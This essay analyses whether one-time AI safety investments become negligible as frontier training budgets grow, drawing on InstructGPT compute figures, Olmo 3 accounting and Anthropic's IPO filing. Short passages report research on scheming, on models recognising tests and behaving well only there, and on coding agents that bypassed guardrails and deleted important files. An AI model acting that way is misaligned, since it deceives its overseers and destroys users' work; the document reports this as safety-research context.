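# Do One-Time AI Safety Investments Become Negligible as Frontier Training Budgets Grow?

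## The claim that safety costs shrink as training budgets grow

AI developers spend part of their safety budgets on assets that outlast a single model, such as simulated tasks for training, collections of tests, records of human preferences, and software for looking inside a model. When a developer builds such an asset once and means to use it for several models, the spending is a one-time safety investment. There is a simple argument that these investments make up a smaller share of total costs as training budgets grow. The asset costs the same whether the next model costs ten million dollars or ten billion, so its share should fall towards zero.

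In a hypothetical example, a set of tests that costs $2 million to build equals 20% of a $10 million training budget but only 0.02% of a $10 billion one. The developer can also spread the $2 million over all the models that use the tests (amortization), so if five models use them, the cost is $400,000 per model. Both effects reduce the safety share, which is safety cost divided by a budget. The share depends on which budget is used, since a laboratory can spend far less on one training run than on research as a whole.

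In its strongest form, the argument holds even if developers don't neglect safety, provided that copies of code and data are nearly free, which they are, and that an old copy still works on a new model, which is less certain. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) discusses this uncertainty for dangerous technologies in general. Some problems are "once-and-done". Engineers dealt with lossy signals by inventing error-correcting codes, and fire-resistant materials protect buildings much larger than the first ones. The paper's example of an ongoing problem is computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. On a graph of required safety investment against capabilities investment, both in dollars, the curve for a once-and-done problem flattens, and the safety share falls towards zero. If the curve instead rises in proportion to capabilities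 investment, the share stays constant.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, though, that few safety investments are purely one-time. Even error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little. He expects the share of resources required for safety to peak while much of the safety research is still undone, then settle at a constant level. That level could be tiny, but his framework doesn't imply that it will be zero. For AI, he suspects the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

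### From raw data to release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and divides the work into stages. The developer first collects and cleans data. In pretraining, the model then learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is hard to direct. Post-training refines the base model, using less computing power and much more human labour. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to filters, tools and a user interface, release it, and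 continue to monitor and update it.

Developers use safety assets mostly in post-training and testing. Post-training has also recently produced a growing share of capability gains, as Bengio and colleagues note. A larger training budget therefore no longer means only more spending on pretraining, and an asset built for post-training has to fit a stage that is changing.

Preference datasets are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, the developer trains a reward model to predict which output they would prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developer can keep the comparisons, but they describe an older model's outputs. On-policy data is made from the outputs of the model being trained, so developers can't produce it before that model exists.

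**RL environments** are simulated task settings in which a model acts and a grader rewards or penalises the result. A safety environment might give a coding model a task that it can finish fastest by deleting protected files, and penalise it for deleting them.

**Evaluation suites** consist of tasks, the software that runs them and the rules that score them. Developers use them on intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one. A suite can lose its value through saturation, when models score too high for it to distinguish between them, or through evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

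Interpretability tools help people understand what happens inside a model. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) to split them into features people can interpret. The training code is easy to copy, but each trained autoencoder is fitted to one particular model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows three of these assets in use. It describes pretraining, then post-training towards the values in a written constitution, with paid crowd workers who choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the model. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training and analysed its internals. It also added two benchmarks to its cyber evaluations and introduced a new suite on election integrity. So even within one release, a developer pays for an inherited asset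 in more than one way. Applying the asset to one more model has a running cost, such as the computing power for a round of tests. Part of the asset, called the replacement fraction, needs rebuilding for the next model generation, meaning a new frontier model with a substantially larger budget or a new method, not a minor update. A cost that rises in step with the training budget is a proportional cost, and its share of the budget does not shrink as the budget grows.

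### Scheming and the price of preventing it

Some of these assets serve to prevent or detect scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend while it appears to comply. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly defines it as covert misalignment, and gives the example of coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a narrower definition, under which a schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimated about a 25% chance of getting a schemer if developers used the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than human and understood its own situation. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes such a model from one that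 eventually takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. A model can be either one without being the other, and the broad definition covers both.

Carlsmith thinks that fairly simple training choices might lower the risk. *New report*, the post in which he announced his study, mentions training on shorter tasks, and more intensive adversarial training before the model understands that it is in training. (In adversarial training, developers search for situations in which a model misbehaves and penalise it there.) Both measures have costs. Shorter tasks could mean giving up an ability that customers want, since Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train models for long time horizons. Adversarial training needs people to devise the situations. The developer also cannot easily check whether the spending worked, because a schemer would behave well on tests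 meant to reveal its motives. That makes the spending easy to cut, especially when a competitor is close behind.

In *Scalable AI control* (2017), alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work, nearly as efficient as the unaligned originals and remaining so as the ingredients of AI improve. Otherwise, he warned, there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one the alignment tax. The EA Forum entry on the term credits Christiano with two broad responses: getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. If safety mainly requires fixed-cost assets, growth in training budgets achieves part of that reduction on its own.

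### Leike's three alignment taxes

How far safety costs shrink as training budgets grow depends on which alignment tax one means. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, described three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from around the start of 2023.

A performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment. It can be measured as the drop in score on a task, but Leike prefers to express it as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Every query requires this extra computing power, so the total grows with the number of users. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback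 to follow instructions, to base models of similar size.

The development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. AI Impacts' earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date, and shows that they can differ for the same method. It rates one family of methods, training advanced AIs to have human values, as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and not very competitive on date.

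The fixed-cost claim applies to the development tax. It gives no reason to expect a smaller performance tax, and it implies less delay only to the extent that reusing an existing asset saves the time of making one. The claim therefore gives only limited reason to expect developers to adopt safety measures. Training on shorter tasks to avoid scheming, for example, would mainly reduce performance, and spreading a fixed cost over a larger budget would not make up for a weaker product. Leike's own example of a tax that may have mattered in the market is also a performance tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safety mitigations than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the two competitors were more widely adopted, though he warns that the products also differed in other ways.

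In discussing the development tax, Leike comes close to stating the claim outright. He says InstructGPT required a codebase for RLHF, the hiring and managing of human labelers, computing power, and researchers' effort. He guesses that this came to between 5 and 20% of GPT-3's development cost, and says that most of it did not depend on the size of the model, so aligning a language model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar amount of effort. Leike knew the project well, but he gives no itemised accounts, and the part of the cost that did depend on model size may grow. A tenfold change in model size is also much smaller than the thousandfold increase in budget from ten million dollars to ten billion.

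Leike makes a stronger claim about research. If an "indefinitely scalable solution" to alignment exists, one that keeps working however capable models become, then the whole cost of finding it is a one-time development cost. This would be the purest example of Cotton-Barratt's once-and-done problem. Leike does not assume that such a solution exists, and he would not count the search for it as a cost of today's models, since they don't need it.

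Leike qualifies this claim twice in the same post. First, right after the remark about size, he writes that the relation is probably reversed in practice, because the higher development cost of larger models justifies a larger effort to align them, such as a larger team. A developer with more at stake may buy more alignment work even if that work has not become harder. If safety spending rises as fast as the training budget, the safety share does not fall.

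Leike's other qualification comes in his discussion of delay. OpenAI had cut its alignment pipeline from about nine months to three, largely by reusing data and code, but Leike calls extrapolating from this flawed because at some point "more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques". Once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, human comparisons stop being a reliable signal, so he wanted AI systems to assist the evaluators. The infrastructure for doing that well was still in development. His point is about time, but it applies equally to money because a new technique needs new assets.

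Three years later, Leike thought this point still lay ahead. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that simple interventions steer current models very effectively. For example, to stop models from taking harmful actions as agents, Anthropic made some supervised training data, RL prompts and synthetic data for reward models, and the measured problem fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This is some evidence that safety assets can stay cheap, though it covers only a few months of models. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models do, and he expects many current approaches not to work in the same way once people can't. The methods had also already changed since InstructGPT, whose pipeline ended in human evaluations. By 2026, Leike's preferred measure was an automated audit, in which one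 AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in the model and another judges the transcript.

### Reuse, validity and choice

Leike's remark about size and his two qualifications concern different questions that are easy to confuse. A suite of tests for whether a coding agent deletes files it should leave alone can illustrate the difference.

The developer can probably reuse the files and the grading rules on the next model with small changes, and finding out costs little. Leike's statement about InstructGPT is evidence on this engineering question, since it concerns the effort of applying a known method to a smaller or larger model.

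The suite may run without errors but no longer measure anything, either because every new model passes or because the new model recognises the test and behaves well only there. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A low replacement cost on paper may only mean that nobody has checked whether the suite still works. Having to replace the suite does not by itself refute the fixed-cost claim. If rebuilding the whole suite costs $2 million in every generation, that cost still falls as a share of a growing training budget.

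Safety spending also depends on how much the developer chooses to do. Even if the old suite is reusable and valid, a laboratory may commission five more because the new model will act with less supervision. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which offers intuitions rather than data, argues that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, extra safety spending can keep reducing risk long after the basic assets exist. Developers may also choose to do less. Anthropic says that for some models that do not push the frontier of capability, it may omit high-effort investigations such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people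 with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. A rising safety budget or a falling safety share is therefore only weak evidence about whether old assets still work.

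## What the InstructGPT figures count and leave out

The best-known figures on the resources needed to align a language model come from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It compares the computing power used for two training runs with that used to pretrain GPT-3, and the ratio is small. The ratio leaves out most of the work Leike had in mind when he guessed 5 to 20%, and post-training has since grown so much that a developer today would get a very different number.

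### Three steps and three datasets

OpenAI started with GPT-3, which it had already pretrained in several sizes up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a test that covered, among other things, how well they recognised potentially harmful outputs.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because few customers at the time sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

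For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings from about 33,000 training prompts to train its reward model. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and the number of comparisons was at least ten times the number of prompts. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because it saved a lot of computing power and because OpenAI had found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

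The third step was reinforcement learning against the reward model, using an algorithm called PPO and about 31,000 prompts. These prompts all came from customers and didn't need labeling. PPO alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI mixed in further training on GPT-3's pretraining data. It called the result PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to this version.

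By then OpenAI had already reused one asset, the prompts customers typed into earlier models, to train later ones. It released a first InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in early 2021. Prompts from such early versions made up 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the prompts used for PPO.

### The compute shares

OpenAI reports compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. These are 0.13% and 1.65% of the pretraining compute, or 1.78% together if the PPO-ptx figure does not already include supervised fine-tuning.

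It is tempting to read the 1.65% as a fixed cost that would shrink for a larger model, but computing power is the part of the bill that grows with the model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in training. Write *N* for the number of parameters, and the ratio is roughly

(6 × *N* × post-training tokens) ÷ (6 × *N* × pretraining tokens).

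The share would have stayed near 1.65% if OpenAI had run the same prompts through a model ten times larger, pretrained on the same amount of text, because *N* cancels out and both costs would have risen about tenfold. The share would have fallen to about 0.16% only if the pretraining text had also grown tenfold. This is a simplification, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power to generate answers, and the reward model can stay small. The costs that don't depend on model size are the labels, the code and the researchers' knowledge, and OpenAI published no amounts for any of them.

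### Costs outside the compute figure

In the same passage, OpenAI makes the broader claim that collecting the data and running all the training, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what it spent on GPT-3. It doesn't specify the fraction, and the claim doesn't cover salaries.

Besides contributing to two datasets, the contractors carried out the main evaluations, rating outputs from one to seven and recording whether each one made up facts, gave harmful advice or contained violent content, among other things. OpenAI trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also hired a second group to check whether people who had produced none of the training data would have similar preferences. Most comparisons got a label from only one contractor "for cost reasons", although contractors agreed with one another only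 about 73% of the time.

The 60 petaflop/s-days also exclude the reward model, the smaller versions of InstructGPT, the versions trained without pretraining data and failed runs. OpenAI hasn't published a total for these, but a later project gives some idea of how much computing they can add. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computing used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final post-training runs took about 138,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). With experiments and failed runs included, post-training took about 1.78 million GPU-hours, or 13 times as much. If the same multiple held for InstructGPT, it would have used about 21% as much computing as GPT-3's final run. The real multiple was probably lower, because Olmo 3 went through more stages and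 each needed its own experiments. But even a multiple of four would give 6.6%. These percentages don't include wages.

This makes Leike's guess of 5–20% look plausible. It is three to twelve times the 1.65%, but it covers people and code as well as computing power. OpenAI's figure is also a share of the computing power for one pretraining run, while Leike's is a share of GPT-3's development cost, which presumably includes researchers and failed runs. If GPT-3's development cost twice as much as its final run, 5–20% of the development cost would be 10–40% of the cost of the run. Leike calls his guess "pretty rough", and nobody has published the accounts that would narrow it.

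### From nine months to three

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports a cut from nine months to three, which is the most direct evidence from this project that safety assets carry over. The pipeline's steps ran one after another, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations, and most needed some debugging before the next could start. Three months was enough for "a pretty good model".

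Reuse cut the delay by about two-thirds, but the remaining third recurred with each new model. If the cost had fallen in proportion to the delay, it would have dropped from 5–20% to about 2–7% for another model as expensive as GPT-3. That assumption is doubtful because a larger team can finish sooner for the same money, and "pretty good" may be a lower standard than OpenAI had set the first time. The saving also depends on whether old comparisons still work on a new model, which Leike does not discuss.

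### Whether RLHF is a safety cost

In all of these figures, the whole of InstructGPT's training counts as alignment. OpenAI defined alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, and by that definition much of it is making a better product. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better value than training larger models. A company with no interest in safety would therefore have had good reason to pay for the same training.

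When training InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness if a user asked for something harmful. It asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Only 0.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained explicit safety constraints. The finished model usually followed users' instructions, even harmful ones, and when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

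InstructGPT still had safety benefits. In tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when researchers asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the request. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

Accountants call this kind of spending a joint cost, because one purchase yields two products and there is no obviously right way to divide the cost between them. Attributing all of it to safety gives 1.65% of computing power, or 5–20% of development cost. Attributing to safety only what a purely commercial developer would not have bought gives close to nothing for InstructGPT. The second method suits the fixed-cost argument better, because that argument is about whether developers will bear an extra cost. But it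 ignores the cost of earlier research. Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, years before it improved a product that OpenAI could sell.

If most of the spending on InstructGPT was commercial, its figures show only that one method that customers wanted anyway was cheap in 2022 and made the model somewhat safer. Safety measures that customers don't want could cost much more or much less.

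### Post-training from 2022 to 2026

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, estimated what Meta spent on post-training its Llama models. He puts the figure for the first LLaMA, in early 2023, at well under $1 million, since Meta did only instruction tuning. For Llama 2, later that year, he estimates roughly $10–20 million, with 1.4 million preference pairs, RLHF and safety work. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, he estimates more than $50 million, with larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. By these estimates, spending rose at least fiftyfold in about eighteen months.

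An outsider made these estimates, mainly from headcount and the price of data, plus computing power. His total for Llama 2 fits his own price of about $5–20 per human preference comparison, at which 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7–28 million. He gives no separate figure for the safety work. Meta's pretraining budgets also grew over the same period, so the dollar amounts alone don't show that post-training took a larger share.

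Computing power gives clearer evidence on the share, and most of the change came with reasoning models. These models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known, and o3 followed four months after its release with ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI takes that figure to mean compute for reasoning training alone.

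OpenAI has not published a total for either model, so Epoch AI looked at models with more public detail. It estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two were first trained on reasoning examples from other companies' models, so their shares are weak evidence of what it costs to develop a reasoning model without such examples.

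Lambert's figure for the same period is much higher. He wrote in Interconnects that post-training could account for 40% or more of the compute in o1-style models, though this was probably too high for the early ones. *How Well Does RL Scale* describes the first round of reasoning models as using very little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this stage, but that companies were quickly raising the amount to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. Epoch AI expected that, if tenfold increases every few months continued, reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of roughly fourfold a year.

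Olmo 3 is the best-documented case since InstructGPT, because Morrison and colleagues report GPU-hours for every stage. Across the whole family, post-training took about 9% of the hours in the final runs and 21% when experiments and failures are included. Even the 21% is too low, because it excludes 4.9 million chip-hours that Ai2 spent, on a different type of chip, generating synthetic data mainly for post-training.

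Some 2026 models use a larger share of their compute after pretraining. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of that later model's compute. These are the vendor's own figures, and Composer 2.5's base model came from another company, Moonshot. A laboratory that pays for its own very large pretraining run will have a lower ratio of post-training to pretraining compute.

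| Model | Compute after pretraining, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B (2022) | 1.65% | OpenAI's figure for the PPO-ptx run |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate, reinforcement learning only |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | 0.7% | GPU-hours from Morrison and colleagues, without shared stages |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 9% | GPU-hours from Morrison and colleagues, without shared stages |
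| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | up to about 570% | Cursor's 85%, if the other 15% is all pretraining |

Some experimental evidence also suggests that the best split changes with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to many small training runs and uses it to estimate the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. GPT-3 is more than 250 times larger than the largest of these models, and splits close to the best one give similar results, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

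The 2022 comparison is also limited because it compares only final runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. At Ai2, experiments and failures took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage and 68.5% in pretraining. A ratio of final runs therefore tends to understate how much compute post-training uses.

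### How much of the growth is capability training

No developer publishes a split of post-training into safety and capability, but Olmo 3 allows a rough comparison. Ai2 made two 32-billion-parameter models from the same base. The Instruct model follows instructions and answers directly, so it is more like InstructGPT, while the Think model reasons at length first. Post-training specific to the Instruct model took about 7,100 GPU-hours, or 0.7% of pretraining, a smaller share than InstructGPT's in 2022. Post-training specific to the Think model took about 96,600 GPU-hours and used 17 times as much energy. Generating answers during reinforcement learning used 87% of that energy, because the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

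On these numbers, teaching a model to follow instructions still takes little compute relative to pretraining, and reasoning accounts for nearly all of the growth. The comparison isn't exact, because both models share an earlier stage of training on reasoning examples, which used another 1.7% of pretraining compute, and the Instruct model also had some reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The 0.7% doesn't measure compute used for safety, for the same reason that InstructGPT's 1.65% didn't.

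What developers say the training is for is consistent with this. Cursor describes its additional training as a way to improve coding ability, speed and efficiency. Lambert lists the stages behind GLM-5, a model from February 2026, as reasoning, agentic (acting over many steps with tools) and general reinforcement learning. Safety may be part of the general stage, but it has no stage of its own. According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, DeepSeek merged reasoning, agentic and alignment training into a single stage for V3.2-Exp. This might make it hard for even the company's own engineers to say what the alignment part cost.

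SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. If so, pretraining had itself become a one-time investment shared by several models, and most of the new training cost of each release was for post-training. Dividing a safety cost by the cost of pretraining, as OpenAI did in 2022, would then be a poor measure of how much safety added to the cost of the next release.

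If safety work stays the same size, the safety share falls as capability training grows. But some safety work happens in the same reinforcement learning runs as capability training, where reusing an old asset can become more expensive even when the asset is free. A developer that trains a reasoning model on InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts has to pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning per prompt each time it uses them.

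## The arithmetic of the safety share

The safety share can be calculated as a fraction of any of three budgets: the cost of a final training run, the cost of developing a model, or a laboratory's total spending on computing. These budgets differ greatly in size and have grown at different speeds, so the same safety programme can be a large share of one and a trivial share of another.

### The cost of a run, a model and a laboratory

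*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. The cost is the electricity used plus the value the hardware lost during the run. By this measure, it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate. GPT-4's run was the most expensive, at $40 million. The paper projects that a run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continues.

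The $40 million is small partly because Cottier and colleagues counted only the hardware value that the GPT-4 run used up, a twentieth of the roughly $800 million purchase price. A $50 million safety programme would equal 125% of the cost of that run, but this compares the programme's full price with the hardware's depreciation. If five models shared the programme, it would cost $10 million per model, or 25% of the cost of the run.

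Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning brought total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, or 19–33% excluding their shares in the company. Those ranges imply that GPT-4 cost very roughly $70–310 million to develop. The staff figures are uncertain because the researchers worked from lists of contributors and had to guess how much time each person spent on the model. Still, a comparison of computing alone, like OpenAI's 1.65% for InstructGPT, clearly leaves out a large part of the cost on both sides.

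A laboratory's compute bill also covers research on future models and service to customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. After three years, a fixed cost falls to a fourteenth of its original share of the budget if the budget grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and to a sixty-fourth if it grows fourfold.

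Anthropic's numbers are more reliable than most because the company published accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 amount and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that these compute costs were 300% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the same fourfold rate. Before the filing, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of a company projection, which implied total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but any safety share for a laboratory without published accounts could be off by a similar margin.

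Part of the growth in training budgets also comes from higher prices. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying more for scarce computing power. When chip prices rise, a fixed safety cost becomes a smaller share of the budget, even though the next model is no larger and no easier to make safe.

### What Anthropic's compute is for

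Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus to estimate how the company divides its compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this (27%), and free access to Claude took at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The filing doesn't divide this remainder further, so outsiders can't work out what the company spent on one training run or on safety.

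A year earlier, the remainder was at least $1.20 billion of a $2.33 billion total. It grew roughly fivefold while the total grew 3.8 times, so a fixed safety cost would have shrunk faster as a share of research computing than as a share of the total.

The table compares a hypothetical $50 million programme with each of these budgets. Each row charges the full $50 million to a single model or year.

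| Budget | Size | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final run (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | 125% |
| GPT-4, whole development (derived from the ranges of Cottier and colleagues) | about $70–310 million | about 16–74% |
| Anthropic's compute, 2023 (Epoch AI) | $433 million | 11.5% |
| Anthropic's compute, 2025 (Reuters) | $7.33 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026, annualized (Tom's Hardware) | at least $11.9 billion | at most 0.4% |
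| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026, annualized (Epoch AI) | close to $40 billion | about 0.13% |

Relative to Anthropic's compute bill, the programme's cost falls from 11.5% to about 0.13% in three years. The 0.13% figure slightly exaggerates the fall because it multiplies one quarter's spending by four. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion and the share will be 0.17%. Either way, if a safety asset really is a fixed cost, it has become very cheap for a company of this size.

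### A formula for later generations

The 0.13% holds only if the programme never needs replacing, rebuilding it never gets more expensive, and applying it to another model costs nothing. A short formula drops these assumptions. It needs five quantities:

- *s* is the cost of building the asset for the first model, as a share of that model's budget.
- *g* is the factor by which the budget grows from one model generation to the next.
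- *r* is the replacement fraction, the part of the asset that the developer has to rebuild for each new generation.
- *h* is the factor by which the cost of building the whole asset grows per generation.
- *p* is the proportional cost, as a share of the budget.

After *n* generations, building the whole asset from scratch would cost *hⁿ* times as much as at first, and the developer has to rebuild the fraction *r*. The budget has meanwhile grown *gⁿ* times. Dividing one by the other and adding the proportional cost gives

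safety share in generation *n* = *r* × *s* × (*h* ÷ *g*)ⁿ + *p*.

The formula applies from the first new generation onwards. For the original model the developer builds the whole asset and pays *s* + *p*.

Suppose the first model has a budget of $100 million and its safety assets cost $10 million, so *s* is 10%. With each generation, the budget quadruples, the cost of building a complete set of assets doubles (*h* = 2), and half of the assets need rebuilding. Proportional costs are 1% of the budget. The second model has a budget of $400 million. A complete set of assets would cost $20 million, so the developer pays $10 million to rebuild half of it, plus $4 million in proportional costs. The total of $14 million is 3.5% of the budget. Over the next two generations, the share falls to 2.25% and then 1.6%.

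If the cost of rebuilding instead grows fourfold, as fast as the budget, the share is 6% in every later generation. This is lower than the original 11% because half of the assets carry over, but reuse lowers the share only once. The rebuilding term keeps shrinking only if *h* is below *g*, and the total never falls below *p*.

| Budget growth *g* | Rebuilding cost growth *h* | Fraction rebuilt *r* | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
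|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 2.25% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6% | 3.5% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.25% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

If *h* is 2 and *g* is 4, a developer that has to rebuild everything (*r* = 1) is only one generation behind a developer that can keep half. So the long-run share depends less on whether an old asset still works on a new model than on how much more, if at all, its replacement costs. Reuse can still save a lot of money and time in the next release or two.

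Safety spending can also grow quickly while its share falls. In the example with *h* = 2, the developer's safety spending rises from $11 million for the first model to $104 million for the fourth, while the share drops from 11% to 1.6%. Of the $104 million, $64 million is proportional cost. At Anthropic's scale, a proportional cost of 1% would be about $400 million a year, eight times the price of the fixed programme.

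The formula treats all safety assets as one, but real assets have different values of *h*, and the asset whose cost grows fastest eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose the cost of nine-tenths of the original assets doubles each generation, the cost of the other tenth grows fivefold, and everything else stays as before. The share then falls from 3.9% to 2.9% to 2.5% over the first three generations, stays near 2.5% in the fourth, and rises to 2.7% in the fifth. Anyone who looked only at the first three generations would wrongly expect the share to keep falling.

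### Plausible values for the two growth factors

Rebuilding costs grow at different rates for different assets, but for work that people do, staff growth gives a rough estimate. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 2 times a year for OpenAI, 2.4 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for Google DeepMind. If safety teams grew as fast as their companies, pay per person stayed the same and each company produced one generation a year, *h* ÷ *g* would be about 0.67 at OpenAI and 0.6 at Anthropic. Both ratios are below one, so the safety share would fall.

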